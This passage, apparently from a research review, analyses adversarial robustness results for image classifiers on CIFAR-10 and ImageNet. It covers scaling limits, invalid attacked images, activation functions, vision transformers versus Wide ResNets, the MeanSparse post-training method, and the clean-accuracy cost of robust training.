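The 90% limit is less certain than the advice about budgets. It is an extrapolation to about a billion times the computation used in the largest run, and it depends on converting a predicted loss into an accuracy. All the networks were Wide ResNets trained with TRADES, so another architecture or loss might have a different limit.

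### Attacked images that people misclassify

A limit below 100% could also arise because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the attacked versions. The three team members then classified the clean versions.

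On average, the human raters were right about 64% of the attacked images that fooled the network. Assuming they would also be right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit in the scaling law. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters identified it, or if one identified it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class.

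Such images violate the benchmark's assumption that the budget is too small to change an image's true class. They also fit the earlier finding that following a robust network's gradient can make an image resemble another class. An attack on a standard network would rarely produce a convincing new object.

Still, the match between the two 90% figures is partly coincidence. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so they misclassified roughly one clean image in eight. About three or four points of their ten-point shortfall would remain without any attack. Three raters from the research team are also too few for a precise estimate.

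Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Removing these images necessarily favours their network, because the raters looked only at its failures. A fair version would have raters check attacked images from several networks, including those the networks classified correctly.

### Pretraining on billions of photographs

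Large collections of real photographs might also help. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 public vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured how often six kinds of alteration made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. The alterations included coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and artistic renditions.

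On average, this failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images, so the fitted line drops by only 13.5 points across the whole range. It fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Models with more data also tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59), so the 3.2-point figure probably includes some of the effect of size.

Careful selection of training images seemed to matter more than their number. The largest DINOv2 model, trained without labels on a curated collection, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data from the web had slightly higher failure rates. These models also differ in architecture and training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of curation.

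None of this measures robustness in the sense used for CIFAR-10, because the alterations were often plainly visible, had no perturbation budget and did not use the model's gradients.

### Activation functions, width and depth

Architectures are hard to compare because the training recipe often matters more. *EasyRobust* (2025), a paper on a training toolkit, reports that its ResNet-50 for ImageNet had AutoAttack accuracy 6.3 and 8.7 points higher than two public ResNet-50s. When architectures are trained with different recipes, the differences in their robustness could easily come from the recipes.

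Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, kept the recipe fixed and changed only the activation function of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They used a self-tuning PGD attack with two losses, which gave nearly the same results as AutoAttack:

| Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ELU | 81.65% | 46.65% |
| ReLU | 83.59% | 47.77% |
| PSiLU | 84.80% | 48.02% |
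| PSSiLU | 83.95% | 48.03% |
| SiLU | 83.05% | 48.54% |
| GELU | 84.59% | 49.12% |

GELU and SiLU resemble ReLU but have a smooth curve where ReLU has a corner. A common explanation for their advantage is that the corner makes it harder to find strong perturbations during training. Smoothness can't be the only reason, though, since ELU in its usual form also has no corner and did worse than ReLU. Making the shape of SiLU adjustable (PSiLU and PSSiLU) did not improve robustness. The 2.5-point gap between GELU and ELU is fairly convincing even with one run per function, but the half-point gaps are not.

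There is less evidence on width and depth. The WRN-82-8 is half as wide as the WRN-70-16 and slightly deeper, but it also trained on more and better images, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of width or depth. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula represents model size only by the total number of parameters, so it cannot be used to predict whether adding width or depth would help more. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of normalization.

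### Vision transformers and Wide ResNets

Wide ResNets long held the CIFAR-10 records, while transformers led on ImageNet, which has far more images. So Wu and colleagues suspected that transformers had done badly on CIFAR-10 because they had too little training data. They used TRADES to train two standard vision transformers, ViT-B/2 and the larger ViT-L/2, on generated images. The table compares them with the Wide ResNets above. The image count for WRN-82-8 is calculated from its computing budget.

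| Network | Parameters | Images processed | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 100 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 100 million | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| WRN-94-16 | over 316 million | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
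| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 500 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The first two networks trained on the same generated images. The transformer was slightly more robust with a third of the parameters and a little over half the computation per image. But its lead was only 0.6 points in single runs, and the WRN-70-16 was a weak baseline, because a much smaller Wide ResNet did better with the same computation.

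The last two rows are better evidence for transformers. Both networks processed 500 million images, but the transformer had 50 million distinct generated images, while the Wide ResNet had 300 million of slightly higher quality. The transformer's robust accuracy was still 1.3 points higher, and its clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher. Training both networks on the same images, with several random seeds, would show how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

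The transformers needed different training settings from the Wide ResNets. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimizer for Wide ResNets, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% clean accuracy, so Wu and colleagues switched to a newer optimizer called Lion. As a control, they trained a smaller Wide ResNet with Lion, and its robust accuracy rose by just 0.1 points. ViT-B/2 did best with a lower TRADES penalty (a β of 3 instead of 5) and a higher share of generated images (90% instead of 80%). It kept improving with longer training, and tripling the number of epochs raised its robust accuracy to 72.5%.

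### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues, modifies a robust network after training without changing its weights. The researchers start from the idea that adversarial training weakens fragile features but does not remove them. They argue that small deviations of an activation from its average carry little information about the image, but that an attacker can still exploit them.

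The method first passes the training images through the network and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel just before each activation function. It then inserts the following rule at those points:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If μ is 0.4, σ is 1 and α is 0.2, every value between 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.4, so an attacker who moves an activation from 0.3 to 0.5 doesn't change the result. A value of 0.7 passes through unchanged. The rule resembles the thresholding filters that adversarial training produced on MNIST. In a ResNet-18, it helped most in the early layers.

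MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered its clean accuracy only from 93.68% to 93.63%. It also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the best CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 44.78%, and that of the best ImageNet network, at a budget of 4/255, from 59.56% to 62.12%. Setting α too high reduces robust accuracy. On another Wide ResNet, accuracy under one of AutoAttack's attacks rose from 73.9% to 74.7% at an α of 0.25 but fell to 72.4% at 0.5.

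The method barely helps standard networks. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, it raised a standard ResNet-18's accuracy from 4.9% to 7.7%, and at 4/255 the network still misclassified almost every image.

The rule could mask gradients, because its output is constant near the mean and its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and tested a ResNet-18 with two further attacks. Under a gradient-free attack, MeanSparse with an α of 0.2 raised robust accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes the rule would erase. It reduced robust accuracy to 53.6%, which is 0.3 points lower than under 50-step PGD but still above the original network's 51.6%.

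The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The adaptive attack still relies on gradients that pass through the rule. A stricter test would attack the record-holding network itself and calculate gradients as if the rule were absent, as Athalye and colleagues did to break several early defences.

The stated reason for centring the rule on the mean is also doubtful. Amini and colleagues tried centring it on zero instead and found larger gains in robustness but larger losses in clean accuracy. Comparing settings with about the same clean accuracy removes most of the difference:

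| Centre of the rule | α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel mean | 0.30 | 83.95% | 51.13% |
| Zero | 0.20 | 84.06% | 50.98% |
| Channel mean | 0.35 | 83.51% | 51.36% |
| Zero | 0.25 | 83.55% | 51.58% |

Erasing small values seems to work about as well as erasing small deviations from the mean.

### A higher figure since MeanSparse

According to Bunzel, the MeanSparse network was still the most robust CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, though the leaderboard's newest models date from 2024. Outside the leaderboard, Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a higher robust accuracy of 76.4%, with 91.9% clean accuracy, for a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

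The new last layer scores each class by the distance from the image's representation to a prototype of that class, instead of by a weighted sum of the activations. The prototypes combine stored averages with averages over the current batch of test images, which the original classifier first sorts into classes. An image's scores can therefore depend on which other images are in the batch.

This design also makes attacks harder to run, because a tiny change to an image can move it to another class's average and shift the prototypes abruptly. Wang instead computed perturbations on two substitute networks and added a gradient-free attack, but perturbations made for a substitute may miss weaknesses of the real target. The unmodified network also scored 74.1% under this protocol, slightly above its AutoAttack score of 73.71%. The 76.4% result is therefore not yet a record under comparable testing.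 The method also lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, while MeanSparse barely changes it.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness must cost clean accuracy in one simple model, but the cost for real networks has to be measured. Bunzel's comparison with standard networks covers 186 robust models on four benchmarks, 184 of them with a match in architecture. But 94 of those matches are proxies, related architectures that Bunzel used because no standard result existed for the exact one. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy with and without the proxies:

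| Benchmark | Robust models | All matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 points | −7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 points | −4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 points | −14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | −8.5 points (30 models) |

The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-100 average that includes them is probably wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel lists as 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies the proxy has 95.34% accuracy, the same figure Bunzel uses for it on CIFAR-10. The standard network used for many of the other CIFAR-100 comparisons has 80.75% accuracy, which would make the gap 5.62 points. The comparisons with exact matches are more reliable, but there are only ten.

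The averages also cover models from several years, and the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk over time. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' wide ResNet lost about eight points, from 95.2% with standard training to 87.3% with adversarial training. Wu and colleagues' best adversarially trained transformer reaches 95.76%, slightly more than that standard ResNet. A transformer trained on the same generated images without attacks might do better still, so the accuracy this one lost to adversarial training is unknown until someone trains one.
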